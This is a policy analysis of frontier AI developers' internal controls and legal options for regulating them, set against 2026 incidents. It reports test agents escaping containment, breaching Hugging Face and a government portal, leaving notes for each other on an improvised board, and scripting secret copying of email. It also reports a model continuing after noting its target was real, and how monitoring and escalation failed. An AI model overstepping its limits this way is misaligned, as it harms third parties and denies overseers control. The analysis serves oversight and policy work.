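# Regulating internal governance and control at frontier AI developers: comprehensive and targeted rules

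## Internal control at AI developers and how it failed in 2026

A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models, which can write software, search the web and work through long tasks with little supervision. There are only a handful. OpenAI makes ChatGPT, Anthropic makes Claude, and Google, Meta and Elon Musk's xAI train competing models. Before any customer uses a new model, these companies train it, test it for dangerous abilities and often use it in their own research. Outsiders see very little of this, so the company's employees are usually the first who could notice a model doing damage and stop it.

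Internal governance is the way a company allocates authority and responsibility for risk among its staff, executives and board. Internal controls are the procedures and technical safeguards it uses to keep its models, staff and systems within set limits and to detect breaches. For example, a block on a test machine's internet access is a control, and so is the software that raises an alarm when the block fails. Governance determines who responds to the alarm and whether that person may shut the test down.

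Internal control at AI developers has several layers. The teams that train and test the models apply the controls from day to day. Separate safety and security teams set limits for them, watch for breaches and respond to alarms. Internal auditors, who are employees but outside the chain of command of the people they examine, check whether the controls exist and work. Executives decide what happens when safety and the schedule conflict, and the board of directors supervises the executives. According to an OpenAI technical report of August 2026, the company's Safety Advisory Group of senior safety staff judges whether safeguards are adequate and advises the leadership, while a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees safety and security practice.

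A government that finds these arrangements inadequate can pass comprehensive regulation or targeted rules. Comprehensive regulation is a single law that governs AI across many uses, sectors and kinds of harm, and it often binds the businesses that use AI as well as the companies that build it. It works like a city's building code, which covers the stairs, wiring and fire exits of every house, shop and school. A targeted rule applies only to a few companies, duties or kinds of harm, like a rule that anyone who owns a lift must have an engineer inspect it every year.

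The choice between comprehensive and targeted rules for frontier developers depends partly on what goes wrong inside them. The public learned an unusual amount about those failures in 2026.

### The Hugging Face breach

In July 2026 AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company whose platform developers use to share AI models and datasets. (An agent is a model that uses tools, such as a web browser, to work through a task in many steps.) The test measured how good the models were at attacking software. OpenAI ran it with some of its usual safeguards off, because testers can't measure how well a model attacks if it refuses to try. Anthropic tests its models in much the same way. The practice is defensible, but it makes safety depend almost entirely on containment, the isolation of the test from the internet and other systems.

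Containment failed. By OpenAI's own account, between 11 and 13 July agents ran their code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, took full control of at least one machine and downloaded four private code repositories. Investigators from the research organisations METR and Redwood Research found that more than 700 agents took part, The Jerusalem Post reported. The agents also got into OpenAI's internal systems. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that they could read 956 secrets stored there, including credentials for the company's security monitoring tool. OpenAI found no effect on its customers' data.

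The weeks before the breach matter more for a lawmaker. In late May an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board, where agents that should have been working alone were leaving each other notes. The team also saw agents reach the internet without permission. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the leaders who handled the security response in early July did not know about the board or grasp what it meant. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert. Responders traced it to the test, and the on-call staff advised that the test didn't need to stop. On 5 July, after agents had overloaded and disabled a shared internal service, the security team opened an incident, revoked the agents' credentials and repaired the service. Testing resumed on 7 July, and by 8 July agents had reached the internet again.

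Monitoring partly worked, because the alarm went off two weeks before the break-in. The failure was in escalation, which means passing a warning to someone who understands it and has the authority to act on it. More alarms alone would not have fixed this, since the people who received this one looked into it and let the test run.

OpenAI gives monitoring a larger share of the blame. Its reviewers found that some agents had earned rewards during training for getting around the limits of their tasks, which may have strengthened the habit. The company had concentrated its monitoring of models' written reasoning on internal coding work and paid less attention to research. OpenAI claims that the monitor it has since installed would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That may well be true, but OpenAI already knew about the breach when it improved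 its monitoring, and somebody would still have had to stop the run.

Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but as a customer worried about its own data. OpenAI received a new internal alert on 19 July, connected the two events on 20 July and told the public on 21 July. The disclosure came eight days after the intrusion ended and about eight weeks after the first warning sign that someone at OpenAI noticed.

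Nearly everything known about the missed warnings comes from OpenAI itself. The company asked two independent investigators, METR and Redwood, to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July, as Fortune (2026) reported when the two reports came out. That period excludes both the May sighting and the June alert. According to a later Fortune (2026) article, the review also left out the separate compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure.

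### Cases that surfaced later

On 4 September, researchers led by the Nightingale Collective published evidence that OpenAI agents had left roughly 17,000 posts on a long-dormant wiki for German software developers. The next day OpenAI acknowledged that it had not disclosed the episode and promised a framework for reporting such behaviour, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). The wiki's moderators had been deleting the pages since June. The researchers noticed that the posting stopped abruptly after visitors with apparent ties to OpenAI looked at the site, and took this as a sign that employees had found out and shut the agents down. If they are right, OpenAI's monitoring eventually caught the problem, but the company did not disclose it. Other outsiders soon traced the same agents to more places, including a chemistry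 wiki that a high school teacher had built (Fortune, 9 September 2026).

The delay is easiest to measure in the Australian Medicare case, because a minister tabled almost 100 pages of emails and text messages in parliament. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) gives the dates. Early on 19 June, Australian time, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending got into a statistics portal belonging to Services Australia, the agency responsible for the national health insurance scheme, and retrieved data that was not public. OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, up to 54 days later. On 10 September, at least 29 days after that, the company emailed a Services Australia inbox for tips from the public, where staff found the message a day and a half later. The Prime Minister's office and the national cyber security officials heard about the incident nine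 days after the email arrived.

Containment failed here too, and monitoring was slow, but the 29 days OpenAI took to tell the government are the hardest part to excuse. OpenAI told the agency that it had found no evidence of access to patient records or personal information, but for those four weeks it had known about a weakness in a government portal that the government did not know about. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told a parliamentary inquiry in Sydney on 6 October that the company had waited because it wanted to understand more of the facts before speaking to the people affected. He said the company now thinks it better to warn early with partial information, and he agreed that the breach might never have come to light without OpenAI's email, as reported in Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*.

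OpenAI found the Medicare breach because the Hugging Face affair had prompted it to search its old records. The search covers about 50 petabytes of data, according to Nairametrics' *OpenAI alerts over 100 organisations after rogue AI agent incidents* (2026), and goes back to November 2025, as Kwon told the Sydney hearing (The Straits Times, *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*, 2026). By 26 September the company had sent notices to more than 100 organisations, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI's rogue AI problem grows as more than 100 organizations receive warnings* (2026). A notice does not prove a break-in, because OpenAI uses the phrase "misaligned agent activity" for a wide range of conduct. On 16 October the company disclosed four more incidents involving financial, medical and government data. It rated two of them "critical" and had taken months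 to discover or disclose them, according to Forlini's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026).

### Anthropic and Meta

Anthropic began its own search on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's first announcement. It reviewed 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet and found six in which a Claude model had gained unauthorised access to real systems, belonging to three organisations. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) traces all of them to a misunderstanding with Irregular, a contractor that supplied the test environments. Both companies wrongly thought the environments had no internet connection, and the instructions to Claude contained the same error. In the most serious case, the model obtained credentials and reached a database holding several hundred rows of an organisation's production data.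 In another, harmful code the model had put online ran on 15 outside systems.

Containment and monitoring failed. Nobody had checked every path to the internet before the tests began, and nobody was watching the logs while the tests ran. The earliest incidents date to April, so they went unnoticed for about three months. Anthropic acted quickly once it started looking. It stopped all its cyber tests on the first day, had identified all three incidents by the second, wrote to the affected organisations on 27 July and disclosed the incidents publicly on 30 July. The two organisations it had reached by then had not noticed the incidents.

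Anthropic considers these cases closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure, in which a model acts against its developer's intentions. That seems fair for most of the conduct, since the models had false information about where they were. But in the four runs that hit the first organisation, Claude Opus 4.7 eventually noted in its written reasoning that the target was real, and it did not stop for that reason in any of them. An internal research model in a different test did stop. Anthropic warns against drawing much from three uncontrolled cases. The distinction probably matters less for control than for research, since a tested boundary and a person watching the logs would have helped with either kind of failure.

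Meta reported a similar breach in August. One of its models had got into an outside organisation's systems during a security test, and the company blamed a misconfiguration that gave the model internet access, Nairametrics reported. If Meta's explanation is right, this was a containment failure like Anthropic's. Anthropic's own count had risen to four by the end of September, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026).

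All of these incidents began in training or testing, so a law covering only publicly released models would not yet have applied.

### Counting disclosed cases

This record can't support a ranking of the companies, because it contains only cases that somebody found and published, and both steps depend on effort. OpenAI's search occupies around 7,000 dedicated processors and costs more than half a million US dollars a day, according to company figures reported by Information Age. A developer that didn't search would have a clean record. Some of OpenAI's long list must therefore reflect its diligence since July, and a competitor's short list could mean either good controls or no search.

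The totals also measure different things. Anthropic's six runs out of 141,006, or about one in 23,500, is the rate for one kind of test at one company. OpenAI's review covers billions of training and test runs, and its figure of 100-odd notices is a count of recipients. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, who sued OpenAI in November, alleges that 80 incidents showed a "loss of control" and that a culture of putting growth ahead of safety is to blame.

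The cases support a narrower finding that is more useful to lawmakers and doesn't depend on any ranking. Two well-funded companies whose business is understanding these models failed to recognise breaches of other people's systems for weeks or months, and the victims often didn't know about them.

### What the companies promised, and what they took back

Both companies changed their procedures after July. The most telling change is at OpenAI, which now expects on-call staff to pause an activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that a severe alert is a false alarm. This reverses the default on 27 June, when staff needed a reason to stop the test. OpenAI also promised to define which behaviour requires escalation and who may halt a run. Kwon told the Australian inquiry that the company would now notify affected parties immediately. Anthropic promised wider monitoring of its test records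 and stricter checks on contractors.

Disclosure did increase. OpenAI published reports of six incidents on 17 September, the first under its new framework, according to Forlini (2026), *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue*. On 18 November it reported that an agent had written scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient but had never run them. The event was only a few weeks old, according to Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*. In November OpenAI also agreed to give four outside evaluators access to unreleased models and internal records. It linked this arrangement to the White House Accord, a voluntary pact that six companies had signed in September.

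These measures are sensible, but the people who wrote them can also delete them. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safeguards required at each level of model capability, once included a pledge to pause development if adequate safeguards were missing. Anthropic dropped that pledge when it rewrote the policy in February 2026. Under the new version, it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors, a change that Semafor described that month as a way to avoid slowing development. There is a real argument for the change, because a developer that pauses alone gives up its position and may make nobody safer.

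Critics read such revisions differently. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group that wants binding federal standards, argues in *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* that within two years all three top developers have retreated from their safety promises or found ways around them. The charge is general, and the group is promoting its own framework. But the two readings of the February rewrite are compatible. If competition makes a promise too hard for one company to keep, Anthropic's promise was weakest in exactly the conditions it was written for, and no outside standard stopped the company from withdrawing it.

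## Deciding whether to intervene, and within what legal limits

Companies often change their own policies, and few people think the state should intervene whenever one does, so a law about how a private company governs itself needs a better reason than a withdrawn promise. For frontier developers, there are four possible reasons. Their failures can hurt people who have no contract with them. Only they have the information needed to judge the danger. Competition gives each of them a reason to cut safety work. And the worst accidents could do more damage than any lawsuit could compensate for.

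Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) made an early version of this case in *Frontier AI Regulation*, a white paper to which staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft contributed. They argued that dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly in a new model, that developers struggle to prevent misuse once a model is widely used, and that models spread quickly. They thought self-regulation was an important first step but probably not enough, and that regulators needed information about the development process and some way to enforce standards.

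Opponents of new rules usually reply that developers already face plenty of pressure to be careful. People they injure can sue, insurers can charge careless companies more, customers can leave, and a scandal can ruin a company's reputation. If that is right, a new law would add costs and bring little benefit.

### Whether lawsuits, insurers and customers are enough

Tort law, under which people sue over injuries, exists largely to protect strangers. Hugging Face doesn't need a contract covering rogue agents to sue OpenAI for negligence, and the prospect of such suits presumably already influences the company. But victims have to know about their injuries to sue, and several victims in 2026 learned of theirs only when the developer told them. The loss also has to be large enough to justify a lawsuit. Cleaning up the German wiki was a nuisance for its moderators, but no lawyer would take the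 case. Liability therefore works best for large, visible harms that a victim can trace to one company.

Insurance has a better record than people often assume. American boiler insurers in the nineteenth century sent their own inspectors into factories and refused to cover dangerous boilers. Boilers burst often enough for insurers to learn why, but frontier developers have produced few insured losses, and an insurer hears of a near miss only if the developer notices and reports it. Insurers could learn more as incident records build up. Even then, insurance needn't replace regulation. When Congress set up insurance and capped liability for nuclear accidents in 1957, federal regulators continued to license reactors.

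Customers are an even weaker check on internal control. Someone who pays for a model can tell whether it writes good software, but not whether the company's test machines are cut off from the internet. A failure in testing also doesn't usually hurt the customer. In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, requested by the state's governor, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) described "systemic opacity" in the industry. They listed safety practices, security practices and pre-release testing among the areas where the public lacks information, and recommended targeted rules on the principle of "trust but verify".

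Concern for reputation did have an effect in 2026, since OpenAI and Anthropic both tightened their procedures under public scrutiny. But problems damage a developer's reputation only when they become public, so a developer that never searches its records keeps its reputation intact. Requiring every developer to search removes this advantage, which is probably the strongest argument for regulating at all.

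The argument from competition is sound but more limited. Some customers pay for caution, especially banks and hospitals worried about their own data, but they have little reason to pay for the safety of third parties. A rule that also bound its competitors would let a developer keep a promise like the one Anthropic dropped in February without losing ground to them. But a state law can't bind a developer with no business in the state, and no American law binds one that operates entirely abroad. The more competitors a rule fails to reach, the smaller the burden it can impose before it starts to favor them.

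The economist Steven Shavell showed in 1986 that a firm unable to pay for all the harm it might cause has too little reason to take care, because bankruptcy caps its losses. California's frontier law counts an incident as catastrophic if it kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion in damage. Google or Meta could easily pay a billion-dollar judgment, so Shavell's argument applies to smaller developers, or to disasters far above the statutory threshold. Bommasani and colleagues acknowledge that experts disagree about how likely severe harms are, so a lawmaker who justifies intervention only by the size of the possible damage is relying on a forecast.

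Hidden information and harm to unsuspecting third parties both occurred in 2026, so the case for intervening on these grounds does not depend on forecasts. These problems justify requiring companies to keep records, report incidents and allow outside checks, but they are a much weaker basis for telling a company who should sit on its board.

### What directors already owe

OpenAI and Anthropic are Delaware corporations, and Delaware law already gives their directors a duty of oversight. In the leading case, shareholders sued the directors of Caremark, a health-care company that had paid about $250 million over illegal payments to doctors. The judge who approved a settlement in 1996 wrote that directors must try in good faith to ensure that the company has a system for bringing serious problems to their attention. He added that claims for breach of this duty were about the hardest in corporate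 law to win.

Delaware's Supreme Court adopted the rule in *Stone v. Ritter* (2006). The court said directors break it if they fail entirely to set up a reporting system, or if they set one up and then consciously ignore it. Either way, a shareholder has to show bad faith, meaning that the directors knew they were neglecting their duty and weren't merely careless.

Shareholders can still occasionally win. In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), the court let a case proceed against the directors of Blue Bell, an ice-cream maker whose listeria outbreak had killed three people. According to the complaint, the board had no committee or routine for hearing about food safety, the most important risk for an ice-cream company. A frontier developer's board that never discussed how to contain its models would look fairly similar.

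OpenAI, by contrast, has a board safety committee, so a shareholder would have to show that directors learned of the warnings in May and June and ignored them. If the warnings never reached the directors, that failure to escalate them would protect the directors from liability. The Caremark rule therefore gives boards a much stronger reason to set up a reporting system than to make sure it works.

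The rule also gives no remedy to Hugging Face or Services Australia, because shareholders bring these suits on the company's behalf and any damages go to the company. Delaware judges apply the rule mainly to breaches of law. In a 2009 case over Citigroup's losses on subprime mortgages, the court refused to hold directors liable for misjudging a business risk. So once a statute requires a developer to report incidents, directors who knowingly neglect that duty risk personal liability, even if the statute never mentions boards.

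Consumer-protection law also lets the Federal Trade Commission and state attorneys general pursue AI developers that make false claims about their safety practices. But a company can avoid this liability by making no claims, so the law on its own creates a slight incentive to say nothing.

### Compelled speech

A disclosure rule compels a company to speak, and the First Amendment limits the government's power to compel speech as well as to forbid it. Most recent disputes over AI rules in American courts are about this limit. *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws* (Sokhansanj and Arnold, 2026) describes three levels of review, and which one a court applies often decides the case.

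Courts apply strict scrutiny by default to a law that dictates what someone must say. The government has to show that the law is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest, and few laws survive. Laws regulating commercial speech, meaning speech tied to a sale or other transaction, get intermediate scrutiny, which requires a substantial interest, a law that directly advances it and a burden no greater than necessary. The most lenient test comes from the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), which lets a state require "purely factual and uncontroversial" statements if they reasonably relate to a substantial interest and don't impose an undue burden. In that case, an Ohio lawyer had advertised that clients who lost would owe no legal fees, without mentioning that they might still owe court costs, and the Court allowed Ohio to require that disclosure.

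The "uncontroversial" requirement has since become a serious obstacle. In *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018), the Supreme Court struck down a California law that made crisis pregnancy centres post notices about their services, partly because abortion is controversial. Sokhansanj and Arnold point out that lower courts then extended the requirement well beyond political controversy. Judges blocked cancer warnings for glyphosate, a weedkiller, and acrylamide, a chemical found in food, because scientists disagreed about the risk, as they do about catastrophic AI risk.

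The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, went further in social media cases. *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024) concerned a law that made large platforms report twice a year on whether and how they defined categories such as hate speech and disinformation, with penalties of up to $15,000 per violation per day. The judges held that these reports were not commercial speech and that the requirement would probably fail strict scrutiny. They left open whether a state may make a platform disclose its existing terms of service and describe how it enforces them. They also suggested lighter duties, such as publishing a sample of removed posts without explaining the removals. Goldman (2024), in *Ninth Circuit Enjoins Much of California's Mandatory Editorial Transparency Law (AB 587)*, objected that the court conceded these alternatives might also be unconstitutional. He is right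 that a legislature can't assume a law based on such a suggestion would be upheld.

Another 2024 ruling, *NetChoice v. Bonta*, concerned a California requirement to report on the risks that online products pose to children. The panel found that the requirement "falls well short" of surviving strict scrutiny, according to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press, which had filed a brief against the law. California had made the reports confidential, so a drafter can't assume that filing a risk assessment with a regulator, instead of publishing it, avoids First Amendment scrutiny.

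#### The 2026 rulings

The closest parallel to a frontier AI framework comes from climate law. On 9 November 2026 a divided Ninth Circuit panel decided *Chamber of Commerce v. Sanchez*, a challenge to two California disclosure statutes. The panel left in place a duty on large companies to report emissions from their own operations and from the energy they buy. It found that a duty to report emissions by suppliers and customers was probably unconstitutional, as was the second statute, SB 261, which required reports on climate-related financial risk. Morrison Foerster's *Ninth Circuit Leaves Core California Emissions Disclosures in Place* (2026) explains that past emissions from a company's own plant are facts, whereas a climate-risk report requires predictions about future laws, lawsuits and reputational harm, and judgments about how climate change should affect the company's strategy.

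A frontier AI framework can contain both facts about a company's own operations, such as "The security team may stop any test," and predictions on disputed subjects, such as the chance that next year's model will help someone build a weapon. A court could well treat such a prediction like the reports under SB 261. The developer's analogy to those reports is imperfect, because a company's control of its own models is much more like its control of its own emissions than like the world's climate. Still, a legislature would be wise to base the duty on what the company does and keep compulsory forecasts to a minimum.

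The evidence also mattered. According to WilmerHale's *Ninth Circuit Allows SB 253 Scope 1 and 2 Reporting to Proceed* (2026), the judges credited studies showing that mandatory reporting of this kind had cut emissions by about 7 to 8 percent. For the duties that failed, they thought the state could have tried something milder first, such as encouraging voluntary disclosure. AI companies would surely make the same argument and point to the White House Accord. A state could answer by citing the disclosures that came weeks or months late in 2026, but it should collect that evidence before it passes the law. The *Sanchez* ruling is preliminary. It concerns which claims are likely to succeed, and WilmerHale expected requests for further review.

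The same court is already hearing xAI's challenge to California's AB 2013, which requires AI developers to post a high-level summary of their training data covering twelve topics, including where the data came from and whether they include personal information. On 4 March 2026 Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block the law while the case continues. The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026) reprints much of his reasoning. He treated the summaries as commercial speech because they help people choose between models. He then applied intermediate scrutiny instead of *Zauderer* because the Supreme Court has rarely used *Zauderer* outside misleading advertising. He wrote that xAI had shown a "distinct possibility" of winning later, but not a likelihood.

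The Knight First Amendment Institute has asked the appeals court for a more relaxed standard, on the ground that accurate information about products serves free speech. Other observers fear the opposite result. Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* reports legal experts' concern that a broad ruling could undo disclosure laws across the country, even if xAI loses. At the hearing on 18 November the judges seemed sceptical of xAI and cited recent decisions upholding disclosure rules on drug prices and climate, as Atkins (2026), in *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law*, reported. The court had published no decision by 28 November, according to Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*

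### Inspections, trade secrets and interstate commerce

A regulator that doubts a company's published account will want to see the records behind it, but the Fourth Amendment restricts searches of business premises and files. In *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the Supreme Court struck down an ordinance that let police inspect hotel guest registers on demand, because a hotel owner who refused could be arrested without first having a chance to contest the demand before a neutral decision-maker. The Court makes an exception for a few closely regulated trades, and in *Patel* it counted only four: alcohol, firearms, mining and car junkyards. Frontier AI would be hard to add to that list. An AI statute can address the problem fairly easily by letting the regulator demand test logs through a subpoena or warrant that the company can contest before it has to comply.

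Trade secret protection limits what the government may do with the information companies submit. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), a case about pesticide data, the Supreme Court held that a trade secret can be property under the Fifth Amendment, so the government may owe compensation for destroying it. Companies had a claim for data they submitted under an official promise of secrecy, but not for data they submitted after Congress had announced the terms of disclosure. The rules should therefore state which parts of a filing the government will publish before any company files.

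A disclosure law's legal risk also depends on how much detail it demands. In 2002, a federal appeals court in Boston struck down a Massachusetts law that would have let the state publish the ingredients of each cigarette brand. xAI similarly argues that AB 2013 would "eviscerate" trade secret protection, according to Bloomberg Law's *xAI Moves to Block California Law Over AI Training Data Sharing* (2026). Swift (2026) sums up the dispute as a choice between the formula for Coca-Cola and the label on a cereal box. AB 2013 looks closer to the label, since it permits ranges and estimates. Safety rules raise a harder problem, because a full description of a company's security controls would also help an attacker. But a framework can state who has the power to stop a test without describing the test network.

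State laws are also limited by the Constitution, which gives Congress the power to regulate commerce between the states. Courts infer from this that a state may not burden that commerce too heavily. The leading recent case, *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), concerned California's ban on selling pork from the offspring of tightly confined sows, wherever the farm was. The Supreme Court rejected the producers' challenge even though most of the cost fell outside California. Similarly, a state can probably regulate AI developers that offer models to its residents, although a developer with a single training process may have to change it everywhere. A state would have a weaker case for regulating a model that nobody there uses. The climate plaintiffs also made an interstate-commerce claim, as Morrison Foerster notes, but the November decision was based on free speech.

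These suits extend beyond California and beyond disclosure rules. xAI sued Colorado's attorney general on 9 April 2026 to stop that state's broader AI Act, according to IAPP's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026). Whether federal law overrides state AI rules is a separate question.

### The European proportionality test

American courts choose the standard of review based on the right at stake. The European Union applies a general principle of proportionality to every duty its laws impose. In *Fedesa* (1990), a case about hormones in livestock, the Court of Justice explained that a measure must be suitable for a legitimate aim. If several suitable measures exist, the legislature must choose the least onerous. The measure's disadvantages must also not be out of proportion to its aim.

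On paper, EU proportionality review is tougher than much American review because it covers any burden on business, not only speech or searches. In practice, the Court of Justice gives the legislature wide latitude on complicated economic and technical questions and strikes down a measure only if it is manifestly inappropriate. Review is stricter when a measure restricts a fundamental right. In *Schecke* (2010), the Court annulled part of the EU rules requiring publication of individual farmers' names and the subsidies they received, because the legislature had not properly considered less intrusive ways to inform taxpayers. A frontier developer has a weaker privacy claim than a farmer, but it could still invoke its freedom to conduct a business and the protection of its trade secrets. EU lawmakers therefore need to explain in writing why a milder duty would not work, much as Californian lawmakers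 do after *Sanchez*.

### Four questions for any proposed duty

A lawmaker can turn most of this into four questions and put them to each proposed duty separately:

1. Is there a real weakness, with evidence behind it?
2. Does the duty address that weakness?
3. Would a lighter duty do?
4. Can someone check compliance?

Outsiders can't see how a developer controls its models, which is a reason to require each developer to publish its risk framework. But OpenAI and Anthropic already had published frameworks in 2026, and their test agents still got out. Publication would address that year's failures only if the framework had to cover internal testing and state who receives a warning, who may stop a test and how quickly they must decide. Employees, regulators and shareholders could then compare what the company did with a fixed text.

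Voluntary publication would be less burdensome, but a company can withdraw it. Confidential filing would protect more secrets but leave customers and researchers uninformed. The safest middle course under American law is probably to make each developer publish the procedures it actually uses, while letting it withhold security details and without prescribing opinions about the future of AI. Anyone can check whether the document exists, but checking whether staff follow it takes records and an independent audit. The requirement is justified if it meets these conditions.

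Government approval of board appointments does much worse. The known failures of 2026 happened among testers, on-call staff and their managers. No public evidence shows that an unsuitable director caused any of them, though little is publicly known about what the boards were told. A government-approved director would depend on the same reports as everyone else. In banking, Britain's financial regulator had approved the directors of HBOS before the bank collapsed in 2008.

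A lighter law could instead require a board committee responsible for safety and a direct line to it from the security team, or let a court disqualify directors who knowingly break the rules. Compliance with an approval rule is easy to check, since the regulator either approved the director or didn't, but a candidate's fitness to oversee frontier AI is a matter of opinion. A government could also use its veto to reward loyalty or to influence the answers the public gets from a company's models. A state would face a further difficulty because American courts generally leave a corporation's internal affairs to the state where it is incorporated, and California, for example, would be approving directors for Delaware companies.

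A narrower version might pass later. US federal law requires a bank in serious trouble to notify its regulator before adding a director, and the regulator can object. A similar power over a frontier developer, available only after investigators had traced a grave breach to the board, would at least respond to a demonstrated weakness.

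## Choosing between a comprehensive law and targeted rules

Once a legislature knows which duties it wants to impose, it has to decide what kind of law to put them in. The European Union put its duties for frontier developers in a general AI law. California, New York and Illinois wrote separate statutes for frontier developers. Texas considered a broad law aimed mainly at uses of AI. Colorado passed one but replaced it before it took effect.

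These laws differ in who has duties, which harms count, how much conduct the law prescribes, whether a company needs approval before release or answers for its conduct afterwards, and who writes the standard. A law can be broad in some of these respects and narrow in others, so a lawmaker needs to know more than whether it is called comprehensive or targeted.

### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, is the fullest example of comprehensive regulation. It classifies AI mainly by what people use it for. It bans everyone, including small firms, from using AI for a few purposes, such as rating people on their social behaviour and then treating them badly in unrelated settings, or reading employees' emotions at work without a medical or safety reason.

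The Act's next category is high-risk uses. In some of these, AI serves as a safety component in products that EU law already regulated, such as lifts and medical devices. Others are on a list of sensitive decisions that includes hiring, school admissions, credit scoring and border control. The provider, the company that puts a high-risk system on the market, has to manage the system's risks, check the training data, keep technical records and make human oversight possible. Before selling the system, the provider also has to complete a conformity assessment, a check that the system meets these requirements. For most of the listed uses the provider does this check itself, so no official has to approve the product. The deployer, the business that uses the system, has to follow the instructions, put a competent person in charge of oversight and tell the people affected.

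Most other AI, such as spam filters and video games, has few duties or none under the Act.

Classifying AI by use is difficult when a model has no particular use. The European Commission's first draft of the AI Act, in 2021, had no chapter on general-purpose models. After ChatGPT appeared the following year, EU lawmakers scrambled to adapt the text, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI rules by the Washington think tank CSIS. They added a chapter that applies to companies that provide general-purpose models, however customers use them. These companies must document their models and give information to businesses that build on them. Companies whose models are powerful enough to pose what the Act calls systemic risk must also test for dangers, reduce them, secure the models and report serious incidents.

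That last group of duties closely resembles an American frontier AI law. It applies to a handful of developers, focuses on severe harm and lets each company decide most of how to comply, guided by a voluntary code of practice that independent experts drafted. The comprehensive law therefore contains a targeted one, which EU lawmakers could have passed separately.

In practice, the EU AI Act's chapter covering the largest models already operates somewhat separately from the rest of the Act. Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) mentions that EU institutions agreed in May 2026 to delay parts of the Act. One reason was that European standards bodies hadn't finished the technical standards that providers were supposed to follow. The duties for high-risk uses now begin in December 2027, or August 2028 for regulated products, according to a July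 report in The National Law Review. The chapter has applied since August 2025, so Europe will have rules for the largest models for at least 28 months without the high-risk rules that make up most of the Act.

### The broad approach in Texas and Colorado

Giovanni Capriglione, a Republican state representative, filed Texas's House Bill 1709 in December 2024. As filed, the bill would have required developers, distributors and deployers of high-risk AI to use reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination, meaning unlawful treatment or results that disadvantage people because of characteristics such as race, sex or age. Deployers would also have had to assess the impact of their systems. The bill would have banned some uses, including social scoring, and created a state AI council and a programme in which companies could test products under relaxed rules.

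The bill did not pass, and in March 2025 Capriglione filed a much narrower replacement, House Bill 149, which took effect in January 2026. It forbids building or using AI with the intent to discriminate unlawfully, and unequal results alone are not enough to prove intent. An employer that carelessly buys a biased screening tool would have been at legal risk under the first bill but probably is not under the second.

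Colorado got further with its 2024 AI Act, which required developers to use reasonable care against known or foreseeable risks of algorithmic discrimination. According to the official summary, *Consumer Protections for Artificial Intelligence* (Colorado General Assembly, 2024), a court would presume a developer had used reasonable care if it had complied with specified duties, such as giving deployers certain information, unless someone proved otherwise. HR Dive (2024) reported that employers and other deployers had to run a risk management programme and assess each system's impact every year and within 90 days of a modification.

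None of this took effect. Legislators postponed the start date from February to June 2026 after failing to agree on amendments. xAI then sued, and the US Justice Department joined the challenge on 24 April, arguing that the disclosure duties compelled speech and that the discrimination provisions forced companies to consider race and sex. On 27 April a magistrate judge approved an agreement between xAI and the state that suspended enforcement, according to Mondaq's *Colorado AI Law In Flux* (2026).

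On 14 May Colorado Governor Jared Polis signed SB 26-189, a bill with broad bipartisan support that replaces the state's 2024 AI law (CBS News, *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law*, 2026). *The Colorado AI Law You Prepared For Is Gone* (Jones Walker, 2026) lists what legislators dropped: the duty of reasonable care, the risk management programme, the annual impact assessment and a duty to report discrimination to the attorney general within 90 days.

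The new law is still broad in one sense. It covers automated tools that materially influence decisions about education, jobs, housing, lending, insurance, health care and essential government services. But it mostly requires notices, records and a second look by a human. National Law Review's *Colorado’s Revamped AI Law Charts a New Course* (2026) points out that it fits neither of the usual types of state AI law, which regulate frontier models or specific uses such as companion chatbots. (Colorado's legislators passed a separate chatbot law in the same month, so even they didn't rely on one statute.)

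The new law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the attorney general may have to wait much longer to enforce it. His department adopted the implementing rules on 19 November 2026 (National Law Review, *Colorado Adopts AI Rules Covering Loan Servicing and Debt Collection*, 2026). Under the court order, xAI has 28 days from adoption, or until about 17 December, to ask the judge to block the law. If xAI does, the attorney general can't enforce the law until 14 days after the judge decides (Moore & Van Allen, *Colorado ADMT Act Update*, 2026).

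### The frontier laws compared on five dimensions

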